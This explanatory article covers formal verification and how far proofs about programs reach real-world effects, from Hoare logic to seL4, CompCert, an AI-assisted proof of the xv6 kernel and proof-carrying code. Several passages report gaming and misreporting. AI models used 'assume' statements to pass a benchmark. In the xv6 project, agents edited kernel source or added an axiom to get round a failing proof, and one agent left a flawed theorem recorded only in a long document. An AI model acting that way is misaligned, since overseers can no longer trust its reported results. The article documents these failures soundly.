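# Provably secure computing and AI safety: what proofs about programs guarantee about real-world effects

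## What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a specification, which is a formula that states which behaviours the program may show. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. A proof can cover every input, whereas testing checks the results only for the inputs a programmer runs.

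The idea is almost as old as the stored-program computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing's example routine computed factorials by repeated addition. He wanted the programmer to write down what should be true of the machine's memory at various points in the routine, so that someone else could check each stretch between those points separately. Robert Floyd attached such assertions to flowcharts in 1967, and in 1969 Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave rules for reasoning about the program text directly.

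For decades afterwards, proofs about sizeable programs took years of expert labour, and few people wrote them. AI is now changing that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Some AI safety researchers propose to run AI-written code, or to let an AI system act, only when a small trusted checker has accepted a proof that the code or the action obeys a human-written policy. How much safety this would provide depends on what such a proof covers, and a one-line program is enough to show most of the difficulty.

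### A limiter and its proof

The program is a limiter. It reads a number x and sets another number y to x, or to 100 if x is larger:

`if x > 100 then y := 100 else y := x`

The standard form for a claim about a program is the Hoare triple, {P} c {Q}. Here c is the program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, and the triple means that if P is true when c starts, Q is true when c finishes. For the limiter the claim is:

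`{true} if x > 100 then y := 100 else y := x {y ≤ 100}`

The precondition "true" places no demand on x. The postcondition y ≤ 100 is the specification.

The proof works backwards from the postcondition. Hoare's rule for an assignment y := e is that Q holds afterwards if Q, with e written in place of y, holds beforehand. When x is greater than 100, the program runs y := 100. Writing 100 in place of y turns y ≤ 100 into 100 ≤ 100, which is always true. When x is not greater than 100, the program runs y := x, and the same substitution gives x ≤ 100, which is what the failed test guarantees. That yields one triple for each branch:

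`{x > 100} y := 100 {y ≤ 100}`

`{x ≤ 100} y := x {y ≤ 100}`

The last step of the proof uses a rule for "if", which Hoare's 1969 paper lacks but later versions of the logic include. When both branches establish the same postcondition, so does the whole statement.

The argument doesn't depend on the value of x, so the result holds for all values. Testing the limiter with 250 shows only that it works for 250. Suppose the programmer had mistyped the first 100 as 101, so that the program compares x with 101. It would still give the right answer for every whole number except 101, which would pass unchanged to y. A tester would find the mistake only by trying 101. An attempted proof would fail in the second branch, because x ≤ 101 does not imply x ≤ 100.

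A tester could try every possible input to a program this small. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can run through them in seconds. Two such inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second.

Hoare pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes, so every triple carries the condition "provided that the program terminates". A program that loops forever therefore satisfies any postcondition. The limiter has no loop, so this condition doesn't weaken the guarantee here.

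### What has to be right

The proof relied on the rule that if x is not greater than 100, then x is less than or equal to 100. This rule holds for whole numbers but not for floating-point numbers, which most computers use to store fractions. Floating-point numbers include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something is false. If x is NaN, the comparison with 100 is false, the program copies NaN into y, and y ≤ 100 is false. The proof is correct for whole numbers, but the program ran on floating-point numbers.

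A proof about a program need not hold on a machine that violates the proof's axioms. Hoare gave this warning about overflow, which happens when a result exceeds the largest number that the computer can store. Some machines stop, some hold the result at the maximum, and some wrap round to zero, so Hoare wrote a separate axiom for each treatment. A proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices, called the machine model.

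The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running system, including the machine model, the proof checker, the hardware and any unverified code. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. For the ARM version, the list includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the condition that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved. *What the Proofs Assume* says these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker.

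The checker can be very small. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, a short section of code called the kernel checks proofs. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several other languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A long proof therefore deserves about as much trust as a short one. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026, is roughly 17 million lines long. Someone has to read the statement of the theorem, but nobody has to read the whole proof.

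A proof can also depend on more than its reader realizes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, invalid proof that Lean accepted. It exploits a function that extracts a slice of a piece of text. When the slice starts at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof used a feature that accepts the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Readers can see this dependence only if they run a command that lists the proof's axioms. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

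### From the number to the room

Suppose y is a speed in millimetres per second, and the limiter is part of the controller of a motor that pushes a carriage along a rail in a workshop. The people who work there don't want the carriage to hurt them. There are several steps between that wish and the formula y ≤ 100.

The processor runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from the line of text above, so a proof about the text applies to the instructions only if the compiler translates the text correctly. The difference between what a program does and what its specification requires is the *implementation gap*. The mistyped 101 is one example, and a compiler that dropped the comparison would cause another. A proof closes this gap only within its model of how the program runs, and only for the version of the program it covers.

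Proving the property of the compiled code itself removes the need to trust the compiler. seL4's developers have done this for some types of processor. Anthropic's proofs also concern compiled code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they establish that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover only particular entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they hold within a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set.

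A proof about processor instructions depends on a description of what each instruction does. For RISC-V, that description is written in a formal language called Sail. Anyone relying on the proof must also trust the tools that translate the description for a proof checker, as the Ethereum Foundation notes of a Lean proof about RISC-V instructions. Engineers can also prove that a processor's design matches the description. According to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), researchers at Oxford and Cambridge proved that, for any stream of instructions, the design of a small processor core performs the memory operations that the Sail description specifies.

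*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) represents an application, its device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor as a single mathematical object and proves the whole correct in the proof assistant Coq. The system controls a lightbulb and receives commands through an Ethernet card, as explained in the talk *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020).

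A proof that reaches down to a circuit's design still doesn't cover the differences between that design and the physical chip. The chip may have a manufacturing fault or run hotter than its makers intended, or a cosmic ray may flip a bit in its memory, and seL4's developers state that their proof does not apply in such cases. The difference between the mathematical model of a machine or its surroundings and the real thing is the *model gap*. Hoare recognized it in 1969, when he wrote that with program, compiler and hardware all proved correct, one could predict results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

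The controller sends a signal that stands for 100 millimetres per second, but the carriage's actual speed also depends on the voltage, the load and the wear on the bearings. If the rail slopes, a heavy carriage may move faster than the motor drives it. Most proofs about software don't cover these physical effects. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, proved a theorem about all the software on a small server without relying on the correctness of any compiler or verification tool beyond Coq's kernel. The theorem relates machine code to network messages and does not cover what those messages cause elsewhere. Someone could go further by writing equations that give the motor's speed as a function of voltage and load, then proving that the speed in those equations never exceeds 100 millimetres per second. Measurements would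 still be needed to check whether the equations fit the real motor.

Even if every part works and the carriage never moves forward faster than 100 millimetres per second, it may not do what people want. The formula sets no lower bound on y, so if x is −5000, y is too, the postcondition holds, and the carriage runs backwards at five metres per second. A program that always sets y to 0 also meets the specification, but its carriage never moves. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the specification requires and what people want.

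A more careful specification solves part of the problem. The programmer can add a lower limit to the program and to the formula, along with a clause that y must equal x whenever x is within the limits. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms for AI systems to implement and prove correct. For some of its harder specifications, the researchers proved that dropping any one clause would allow unintended behaviour. A specification for sorting, for example, must require the output to contain the same items as the input, or a program could return any sorted list. But no clause about y covers a hand between the carriage and the wall, and 100 millimetres per second is fast enough to crush one.

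Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security and regards proof as one safeguard among several, calls the model gap and the specification gap together the "world-spec gap". The term fits because a proof about the program can't settle either one. The two gaps need different remedies, though. Measuring the motor narrows the model gap, but it would not have revealed the hand, which falls in the specification gap.

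### Why undecidability is not an obstacle

Two theorems rule out a general procedure for verifying programs, though not proofs about particular programs. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it keeps y at or below 100.

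Both theorems concern a single procedure that must answer correctly for every program. Formal verification does not need such a procedure, because the programmer can choose a program that is correct for a simple reason and write that reason down as a proof. The checker only has to follow the steps of the proof, which always finishes. It is easy to write a program that is hard to verify this way. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Proving that it runs forever would prove Goldbach's conjecture, but programmers do not need such a program to control a motor. The drawback of this approach is that the checker also rejects correct programs that come without a proof.

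In a 1949 talk, Turing asked the programmer to supply a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops, so that the person checking need only confirm that each step lowers it. A simple loop from Leroy's lecture shows the method. It starts x at 0 and adds 1 as long as x is below 10. The assertion 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 is true at the start and remains true after every round, so when the loop ends, with x no longer below 10, x must equal 10. The quantity 10 − x falls by 1 each round, so the loop ends. For a harder program, finding the assertion and the quantity can be most of the work, and undecidability implies that no tool will find them in every case. Some programs therefore take a lot of work to prove, and how much has to be learned from experience.

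### Where people disagree

The limiter's proof is undisputed, and the lightbulb controller shows that such proofs can extend down to the design of a simple processor. Researchers disagree about how much a proof can cover beyond that design, from the physical chip to the room around it. Some think people can model devices and their physical surroundings well enough for proofs to bound what powerful AI systems do in the world. Others, including Dougherty, think proof can ensure that software matches its specification, but that other safeguards must deal with everything else. Sceptics argue that a proof applies only to a model, and that no available model of physical effects is good enough to support a guarantee.

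## How verified software is built, from language to machine code

Finding the assertions for a loop is only part of a proof. Languages for verified programming differ in how much of the rest they automate and in what must be correct for the finished proof to be trusted.

### Dafny and Verus

Linear search is a small program with a loop. It looks through a row of numbers for a given one, the key, and returns the first position where it finds it. Here it is in Dafny, a language that began at Microsoft Research and that Amazon now supports:

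```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == key
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != key
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
    decreases a.Length - i
  { i := i + 1; }
}
```

Positions start at 0, so an array of length n has positions 0 to n − 1, and the program returns n if the key is absent. The `ensures` lines state the postcondition, which requires that the answer lies between 0 and n, that the returned position holds the key unless that position is n, and that no earlier position holds the key. A precondition would go in a `requires` line, but this search needs none. A program's preconditions and postconditions together form its contract.

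The `invariant` lines are assertions that must hold every time the program reaches the loop's test, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 in the loop from Leroy's lecture. The `decreases` line names a quantity that falls in every iteration and cannot fall forever, as Turing asked for in 1949.

From these lines Dafny derives a set of formulas called proof obligations. If they are all true, the program meets its contract:

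- The invariants hold at the start. With i = 0, the range 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n is right, and there are no positions before 0 to worry about.
- Each round preserves them. Suppose they hold and the loop's test succeeds, so that i < n and a[i] is not the key. After i goes up by 1, the positions before it are the old ones, which the invariant covers, and the old i, which the test has just covered.
- They imply the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when i = n or a[i] is the key, and the `ensures` lines follow in both cases.
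- The quantity n − i falls by 1 each round and never drops below 0.
- The program never reads outside the array, because it checks i < n before it reads a[i].

An automatic solver called Z3 checks these obligations, so the programmer proves none of them by hand. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, turns the obligations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3. Z3 searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it establishes that there are none, the obligation holds. If it finds some, or stops without an answer, Dafny rejects the program.

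Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects the code, even though it is unchanged and still correct. When reasoning about what comes after the loop, the solver can use only the remaining invariants and the fact that the loop's test failed, and these don't rule out an earlier copy of the key. The programmer then has to work out whether the code is wrong or the invariants are too weak. The search has six lines of annotation and three of code, which isn't unusual. Erfan and colleagues report that writing such annotations is still the main bottleneck in verification.

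Verus applies the same method to programs in Rust, a language that many programmers now use for low-level software. The contracts and invariants look similar, but the programmer also has to satisfy Rust's rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory, which makes the proofs harder to finish.

Anyone who relies on a Dafny or Verus proof trusts the translation into formulas, the solver, and the compiler that produces the executable code, all of which are large programs. Neither tool ordinarily produces a proof that a small independent checker could recheck, so a bug in the translation could let a false obligation through. Both languages also have an `assume` statement, which makes the solver accept a formula without proof. A program that assumes a contradiction passes every check. Zhao and colleagues caught AI models doing this in their benchmark, so the reader of a verified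 program has to check for `assume` statements as well as read the contract.

### Lean and Rocq

In Lean the same search is a mathematical function, and the claim about it is a separate theorem (here without its proof):

```
def find (key : Int) : List Int → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => if x = key then 0 else find key xs + 1

theorem none_before (key : Int) (l : List Int) (k : Nat) :
    k < find key l → l[k]? ≠ some key
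```

For an empty list, the answer is 0. For a list with first element x followed by the list xs, the answer is 0 if x is the key, and otherwise one more than the answer for xs. The theorem, which corresponds to the last `ensures` line in Dafny, is that if k is less than the answer, the element at position k is not the key.

The proof is by induction on the list. An empty list gives the answer 0, and no k is less than 0. If the first element is the key, the answer is again 0. Otherwise position 0 holds x, which is not the key, and position k + 1 of the whole list is position k of xs, where the theorem holds by the induction hypothesis. The induction hypothesis takes the place of a loop invariant, and for harder programs someone still has to find a strong enough hypothesis.

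In Lean, a proof is a piece of data. A proof of "for every k, if A then B" is a function that takes a number k and a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks the proof by confirming that the function has the type the theorem requires, much as a compiler checks types and rejects a program that adds a number to text. Rocq, which many older papers call Coq, works the same way.

People seldom write such functions by hand. They use commands called tactics, which build the function for them. A tactic may use any method, including an elaborate search or a suggestion from an AI model. If a faulty tactic builds a wrong proof, the kernel rejects it. The trusted base therefore excludes tactics and contains only the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which appears in the list of axioms that a proof depends on.

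Proofs take more work in Lean. Z3 can settle a small fact about arithmetic unaided, but a Lean proof must contain every step, even if a tactic supplies many of them. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark sets identical contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and most of the AI models they tested completed far fewer problems in Lean than in Dafny.

Lean's small kernel checks the proof about `find`, but the theorem covers only the mathematical function, not the processor instructions that Lean's compiler generates for it. A programmer can also describe another programming language, or a processor, inside the proof assistant and prove theorems about its programs, as Erbsen and colleagues did for the lightbulb controller. The verified compiler and the kernels below all depend on this technique.

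### Joining layers by refinement

Call one possible record of everything a program reads and writes, from start to finish, a behaviour. A specification usually allows many behaviours. A program refines its specification if every behaviour of the program is among those that the specification allows, and the same relation can hold between machine code and source code. Writing B for the set of behaviours, a chain of two such relations is

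B(machine code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ B(specification)

Suppose every behaviour in B(specification) has some property, such as never writing outside the program's own memory. Every behaviour of the machine code is also a behaviour of the source, and the specification allows every behaviour of the source. The machine code therefore has the property too, without a separate proof.

The lower level may make choices that the upper one leaves open. For example, a looser specification of the search could accept any position that holds the key. For the array 7, 3, 7 and the key 7, it would allow the answers 0 and 2. The program above always answers 0, so it refines this specification. Refinement preserves properties that a single execution can violate, but it can lose secrecy, which depends on a comparison between executions.

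To prove that one level refines another, people usually look for a relation between their states that every step preserves. A compiler might drop the counter i from the search and keep the memory address p of the current element, since that saves a calculation in each round. If every element takes 8 bytes and the array begins at the address b, the relation is p = b + 8i. It holds at the start, when i = 0 and p = b. In each round the source program adds 1 to i and the machine code adds 8 to p, and b + 8(i + 1) = p + 8, so the relation still holds. Both programs therefore read the same elements in the same order, stop in the same round and give the same result, as long as the addresses don't exceed the largest number the processor can hold. The proof has to establish that too.

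### CompCert

A compiler consists of many such transformations, and CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that all of them are sound. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) summarizes Leroy's proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning from Clight, a large subset of C, down to PowerPC assembly code. Each compiler pass translates the program into a slightly lower-level language and has its own proof, and the inclusions chain together as above.

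The theorem is about the compiler, so it covers every program compiled with it. But it guarantees nothing about a program that performs an operation whose effect C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A proof about the source program has to rule out such operations first.

CompCert dates from 2005. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work of building it at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The same essay proposes a plan for AI-written software in which a model writes a program and its proof, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a verified compiler produces the executable. The user would then need to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

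CompCert's theorem relates a mathematical description of C to a mathematical description of assembly code, so it applies to real programs only if both descriptions are accurate. The compiler is written in Rocq, and unproved software translates it into a program that can run. An ordinary assembler and linker then turn the compiler's output into the final executable file. Testers have found faults in the unproved parts around CompCert's core.

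### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system for itself, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported its proof in 2009, when the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Working in the proof assistant Isabelle, they linked an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does to a detailed design, and the design to the C code, by refinement.

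The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the effort at about 20 person-years, while Erfan and colleagues put it at 11, which excludes the tools and libraries the team had to build first.

seL4's developers point out that such a strong statement rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks, without a separate proof for each. They also warn that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

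The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers later removed this assumption through translation validation. They compile the kernel with a standard optimizing compiler and prove that the resulting binary refines the C code. This check has to be repeated whenever the kernel changes, but it doesn't require a compiler that has been proved correct for every program, as CompCert has.

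seL4's developers say faults could remain in its assembly code, its start-up code, and its handling of caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), though people have thoroughly reviewed all these parts by hand. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a table that the kernel maintains. The TLB stores recent translations. If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program without clearing the TLB, the program may go on using the page. According to the developers, the proof explicitly assumes, in formal logic, that the functions managing the TLB and caches work correctly and have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. They attribute such assumptions to limited resources rather than a limit of the method.

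### The xv6 kernel, proved from its machine code

Work at MIT supports them on several of these assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about the binary file of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It runs several programs at once on several processors, stores files, and recovers after a power cut. xv6 was not designed with proof in mind, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich only fixed bugs and made a few minor changes. Their framework for such proofs is called MachCSL.

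The work differs from seL4's mainly in how much of the machine it brings inside the proof:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Outside the trusted base on some processors | Outside the trusted base |
| Assembly and start-up code | Trusted after manual review | Inside the proof |
| Address translation and TLB | Assumed to work | Inside the machine model |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Assumed absent or well behaved | Disk controller inside the machine model |
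| Processors running the kernel | One | Eight |
| Secrecy between programs | Proof exists for some configurations | No proof |

The machine model starts from the official RISC-V description in Sail, which covers a single processor down to the separate stages of one instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put eight such processors together and added their own models of shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and the power supply. All of these run at the same time, and the model allows every interleaving of their steps. For example, one processor may change a table while another is halfway through using it to translate an address.

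Shared memory needed special care, because a processor holds its writes in a buffer before other processors see them. The model represents memory as a log of writes. Suppose x contains 0 and processor A writes 1 to it, which adds an entry to the end of the log. Processor B has a marker showing how much of the log it must already have seen, and it may read x as of any position from that marker onwards. If the marker comes before A's entry, B can get either 0 or 1. Once it has read 1, it can't go back to 0. Certain synchronization instructions move a processor's marker to the end of the log, so it must see every write already there.

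The power can fail between any two steps. The machine then restarts with memory loaded from the kernel file and the disk unchanged.

**Specifications for instructions and functions.** The steps of eight processors and several devices can interleave in too many ways for a proof to consider each one. MachCSL avoids enumerating them by using concurrent separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic in which a proof must own a piece of memory before it can reason about using it. The formula a ↦ v means that location a contains v and that no other proof currently owns a.

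For example, a kernel function may add 1 to a shared counter in three instructions: load the counter, add 1 and store the result. If two processors do this at once, one addition may get lost. The function therefore acquires a lock first and releases it afterwards. In the proof, the lock has an invariant: either the lock's memory word contains 0 and the invariant owns the counter, or the word contains 1 and ownership of the counter has passed to some proof. To acquire the lock, a processor writes 1 to the word and reads the old value in a single indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the lock was free and ownership of the counter passes to the function's proof. If it was 1, the processor tries again. While the function's proof owns the counter, the three instructions can be verified as though nothing else were running.

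Each instruction has a specification in the same style. The instruction LI loads a constant into a register. Its rule requires that the program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) contains an address i, that the instruction at i is LI, and that the proof owns the target register. Afterwards the target register contains the constant and the program counter contains i + 2. Everything else the proof owns stays the same, so the rule doesn't need to include it.

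A Hoare triple describes what is true when a program finishes, but a processor never finishes, and an interrupt may divert it at any moment. MachCSL therefore replaces the postcondition with the claim that the processor can safely run forever from its current state. The specification of the function that acquires a lock is roughly that if it is safe to continue at the return address with ownership of the counter, then it is safe to start the function. The caller's proof shows that the condition holds, and the function's own proof shows that the conclusion follows from it. Combining such proofs function by function shows that the processor can safely run from its first instruction after power-on.

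The kernel stays safe even if the ordinary programs running on it have no specification. A separate theorem, proved by induction on the processor's cycles, shows that a program running arbitrary instructions with user privileges either stays within its own memory or passes control to the kernel at the address the kernel has chosen.

Specifications of this kind can be true and useless. If one required ownership of the same location twice, no caller could satisfy it, and a proof of it would guarantee nothing. MachCSL therefore ends with an adequacy theorem, which turns the result into a plain statement about executions of the machine model. Proving it requires setting up every invariant from the actual starting state, which is impossible if specifications conflict. This requirement exposed a bug in xv6, which wrote to the serial port both for user programs and for its own diagnostic messages.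 Each piece of code had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the port's output buffer. Ownership could not be set up for both, and the two pieces of code could in fact collide and overflow the buffer.

**Leaving the compiler out.** Because these proofs are about the bytes that the compiler produced, they have to deal with whatever the compiler did, and one optimization took the researchers by surprise. The kernel finds the position of an entry in a table by dividing a distance in memory, d, by 360, the size of an entry. Division is slow, and the compiler replaced it with a shift and a multiplication. Since 360 = 8 × 45, a shift by three binary places divides by 8, which leaves 45 times the position. The compiler then multiplies by a constant M chosen so that 45 × M leaves the remainder 1 on division by 2⁶⁴. Processor arithmetic keeps only that remainder, so the result is

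(d ÷ 8) × M = position × 45 × M = position

This works only because d is always an exact multiple of 360, and the proof includes that fact.

The drawback is that the proof applies only to one particular binary file. A small edit to the source code can move addresses throughout the binary and break unrelated proofs. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times during the project. AI agents repaired the proofs, typically in about 35 minutes and at worst in 12 hours.

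The final theorem is about what appears on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce in reply is `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers pipelines of simple commands and files that must survive a power cut. It applies to the kernel and seven user programs, but locks, page tables and separation logic don't appear in its statement.

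The theorem has definite limits. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the command shell, the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the console, although the kernel's invariants still hold. A user can also run an unproved program in a sandbox, which keeps it from opening or deleting files. The theorem then allows any console output until the next restart, because the program could print a fake prompt. The theorem does not require the system to produce any output, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel in an emulator to confirm that it does reply. They also did not prove that one program cannot learn another's data.

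**Bugs.** The work found ten faults in the kernel and one in a user program. Some would have been hard to find by testing, since xv6's developers had tested it only on the emulator QEMU, which tolerates errors that real chips may not. For example, RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache after the memory they came from has changed. xv6 didn't clear this cache when it started a new program, so the processor could have executed instructions from an earlier one.

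Another fault was in the official Sail description of RISC-V, which is part of the trusted base. When a processor uses a page of memory, it marks the page's entry in the translation table. In the Sail model, the processor wrote this mark without checking whether another processor had cleared the entry in the meantime, which could restore access to a page that the kernel had taken away. The researchers noticed the fault because they could not prove their invariant about the table, and Sail's maintainers confirmed it.

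A proof attempt can find a fault like that because the model allowed something it should not have. If a model omits something that real hardware does, the proof gets easier, so no failed proof reveals the omission. The researchers therefore also ran 77 small test programs on QEMU, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and checked that the model could reproduce each result. They found 35 discrepancies. Their first disk model carried out requests in order, but QEMU's disk can reorder them. Their first memory model made every write visible to every processor at once, which the QEMU results also contradicted. They changed both models and repaired the proofs. The tests cover only a sample of what the hardware can do.

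**Effort and the role of AI.** The project took 102 days from the first idea to the full theorem, with many copies of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code working in parallel. Of the development's roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq, tools generated about 330,000 and agents wrote the rest. The kernel part alone has roughly 109 lines for each line of xv6, nearly five times seL4's ratio. Some of the difference comes from verifying machine code rather than C, and some from the agents' long-winded style, since a later translation into Lean was half the size. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented servers.

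The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many only told the agents to finish the proof of a certain function. They report that the agents were good at proofs once a function had a clear specification, but poor at inventing abstractions or deciding which proof should own which piece of shared memory. On the file system, the agents at first reasoned about individual bytes on the disk and made little progress until the researchers had them define files and directories as abstractions. Three parts of the design took three attempts each. Kaashoek is one of xv6's original authors, and both men had verified file systems before, so the 102 days they took doesn't show how long a newcomer would need.

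The checker did not catch everything that went wrong. One function could not be verified because of a previously undiscovered bug elsewhere in the kernel. In one attempt, an agent changed the kernel's source code to get around the problem, and in another it added the fact it needed as an axiom. Rocq accepts proofs that rely on any axiom, but the researchers had set up an automatic report of the axioms in use, which revealed the addition.

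At another point, the project had a theorem about recovery after a power cut that was validly proved but worthless, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the projects were complete.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich list the components that must still be trusted: Rocq's kernel, the command that reports axioms, the Sail model, the tool that translates Sail into Rocq, a Python script that copies the binary file into Rocq, and their own models of memory, devices and power. Translation tools like this one can contain errors. When an agent moved the project to Lean, it found that the corresponding tool for Lean mistranslated the words "and" and "or".

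The statement of the console theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions that the researchers wrote and 21,000 lines generated from Sail. A sceptical reader has to read or trust these lines but can ignore the other 1.57 million or so.

The theorem also depends on the memory model, which builds on an optional RISC-V extension with stricter ordering. RISC-V's standard rules let processors reorder reads and writes more freely than the model does, so on a chip that uses the full freedom of those rules, the kernel could run in ways that the proof doesn't cover.

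## Programs that carry their own proofs

xv6 can safely run programs that nobody has proved, because the processor confines them to their own memory. That confinement does not apply to code that runs inside the kernel, and applications sometimes need to install such code for speed. A network monitor, for example, may want a few of the packets that arrive and none of the rest. Copying every packet out of the kernel is slow, so operating systems let the application supply a small program, called a packet filter, that runs in the kernel and picks out the packets it wants. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite anything in the kernel's memory.

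In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier of a kernel extension send a proof with it. They called the combination proof-carrying code.

### The protocol

1. The receiver, such as a kernel, publishes a safety policy. It contains a condition for each potentially dangerous instruction, the facts that a program may assume when it starts, and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
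2. The producer writes or compiles the machine code and runs a program called a verification-condition generator on it. The generator turns the code into a formula. If the formula is true, the code never violates the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
4. The receiver runs its own copy of the generator on the code that arrived, and so obtains the formula without relying on the producer.
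5. The receiver's proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the receiver runs the code directly on the processor, as often as it likes, without further checks.

The receiver does not need to trust the producer, or the compiler and theorem prover that the producer used. If someone alters the code on the way, its formula will almost always change and the proof will no longer fit. If someone alters both the code and the proof so that the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, since it shows who sent a program but not whether the program is safe. Because the protocol does not require trust in the producer, it also attracts people who want to apply it to AI-written code or build it into plans for controllable AGI.

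### Reading an array

Suppose an array starts at address b and holds n numbers of 8 bytes each. Write readable(x) if the policy allows a program to read the 8 bytes at address x. The policy lets the program assume that

for every k, if 0 ≤ k < n, then readable(b + 8k)

The producer sends this loop, which adds up the numbers:

```
1      i := 0
2      s := 0
3  L:  if i >= n jump to E
4      v := memory[b + 8*i]
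5      s := s + v
6      i := i + 1
7      jump to L
8  E:  return
```

It also sends an invariant for the point L, 0 ≤ i. Without one, the generator would have to follow the loop round and round. With one, it can work backwards through a single round, using the same substitution as in the proof of the limiter:

- Line 7 jumps to L, where the invariant must hold, so the condition is 0 ≤ i.
- Line 6 replaces i with i + 1, which gives 0 ≤ i + 1.
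- Line 5 changes only s, which the condition doesn't mention.
- Line 4 reads memory, so the generator adds the policy's condition for reading: readable(b + 8i) and 0 ≤ i + 1.
- Line 3 lets the program reach line 4 only if i < n, so the condition has to hold only in that case.

The invariant must also hold on first reaching L, when i is 0. The complete formula is therefore

0 ≤ 0, and for every i, if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then readable(b + 8i) and 0 ≤ i + 1

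In the proof, substituting i for k in the policy's assumption gives readable(b + 8i). Since i is at least 0 and less than n, i + 1 can't overflow and is also at least 0. The loop therefore reads only at addresses from b to b + 8(n − 1), and the last read ends on the array's last byte.

If line 3 had `i > n` instead of `i >= n`, the program would reach line 4 whenever i ≤ n, and the formula would require readable(b + 8n) when i = n. If b is 1000 and n is 3, the array's elements are at 1000, 1008 and 1016, but the faulty loop would also read at 1024. The policy's assumption doesn't cover that address, so the formula would have no proof.

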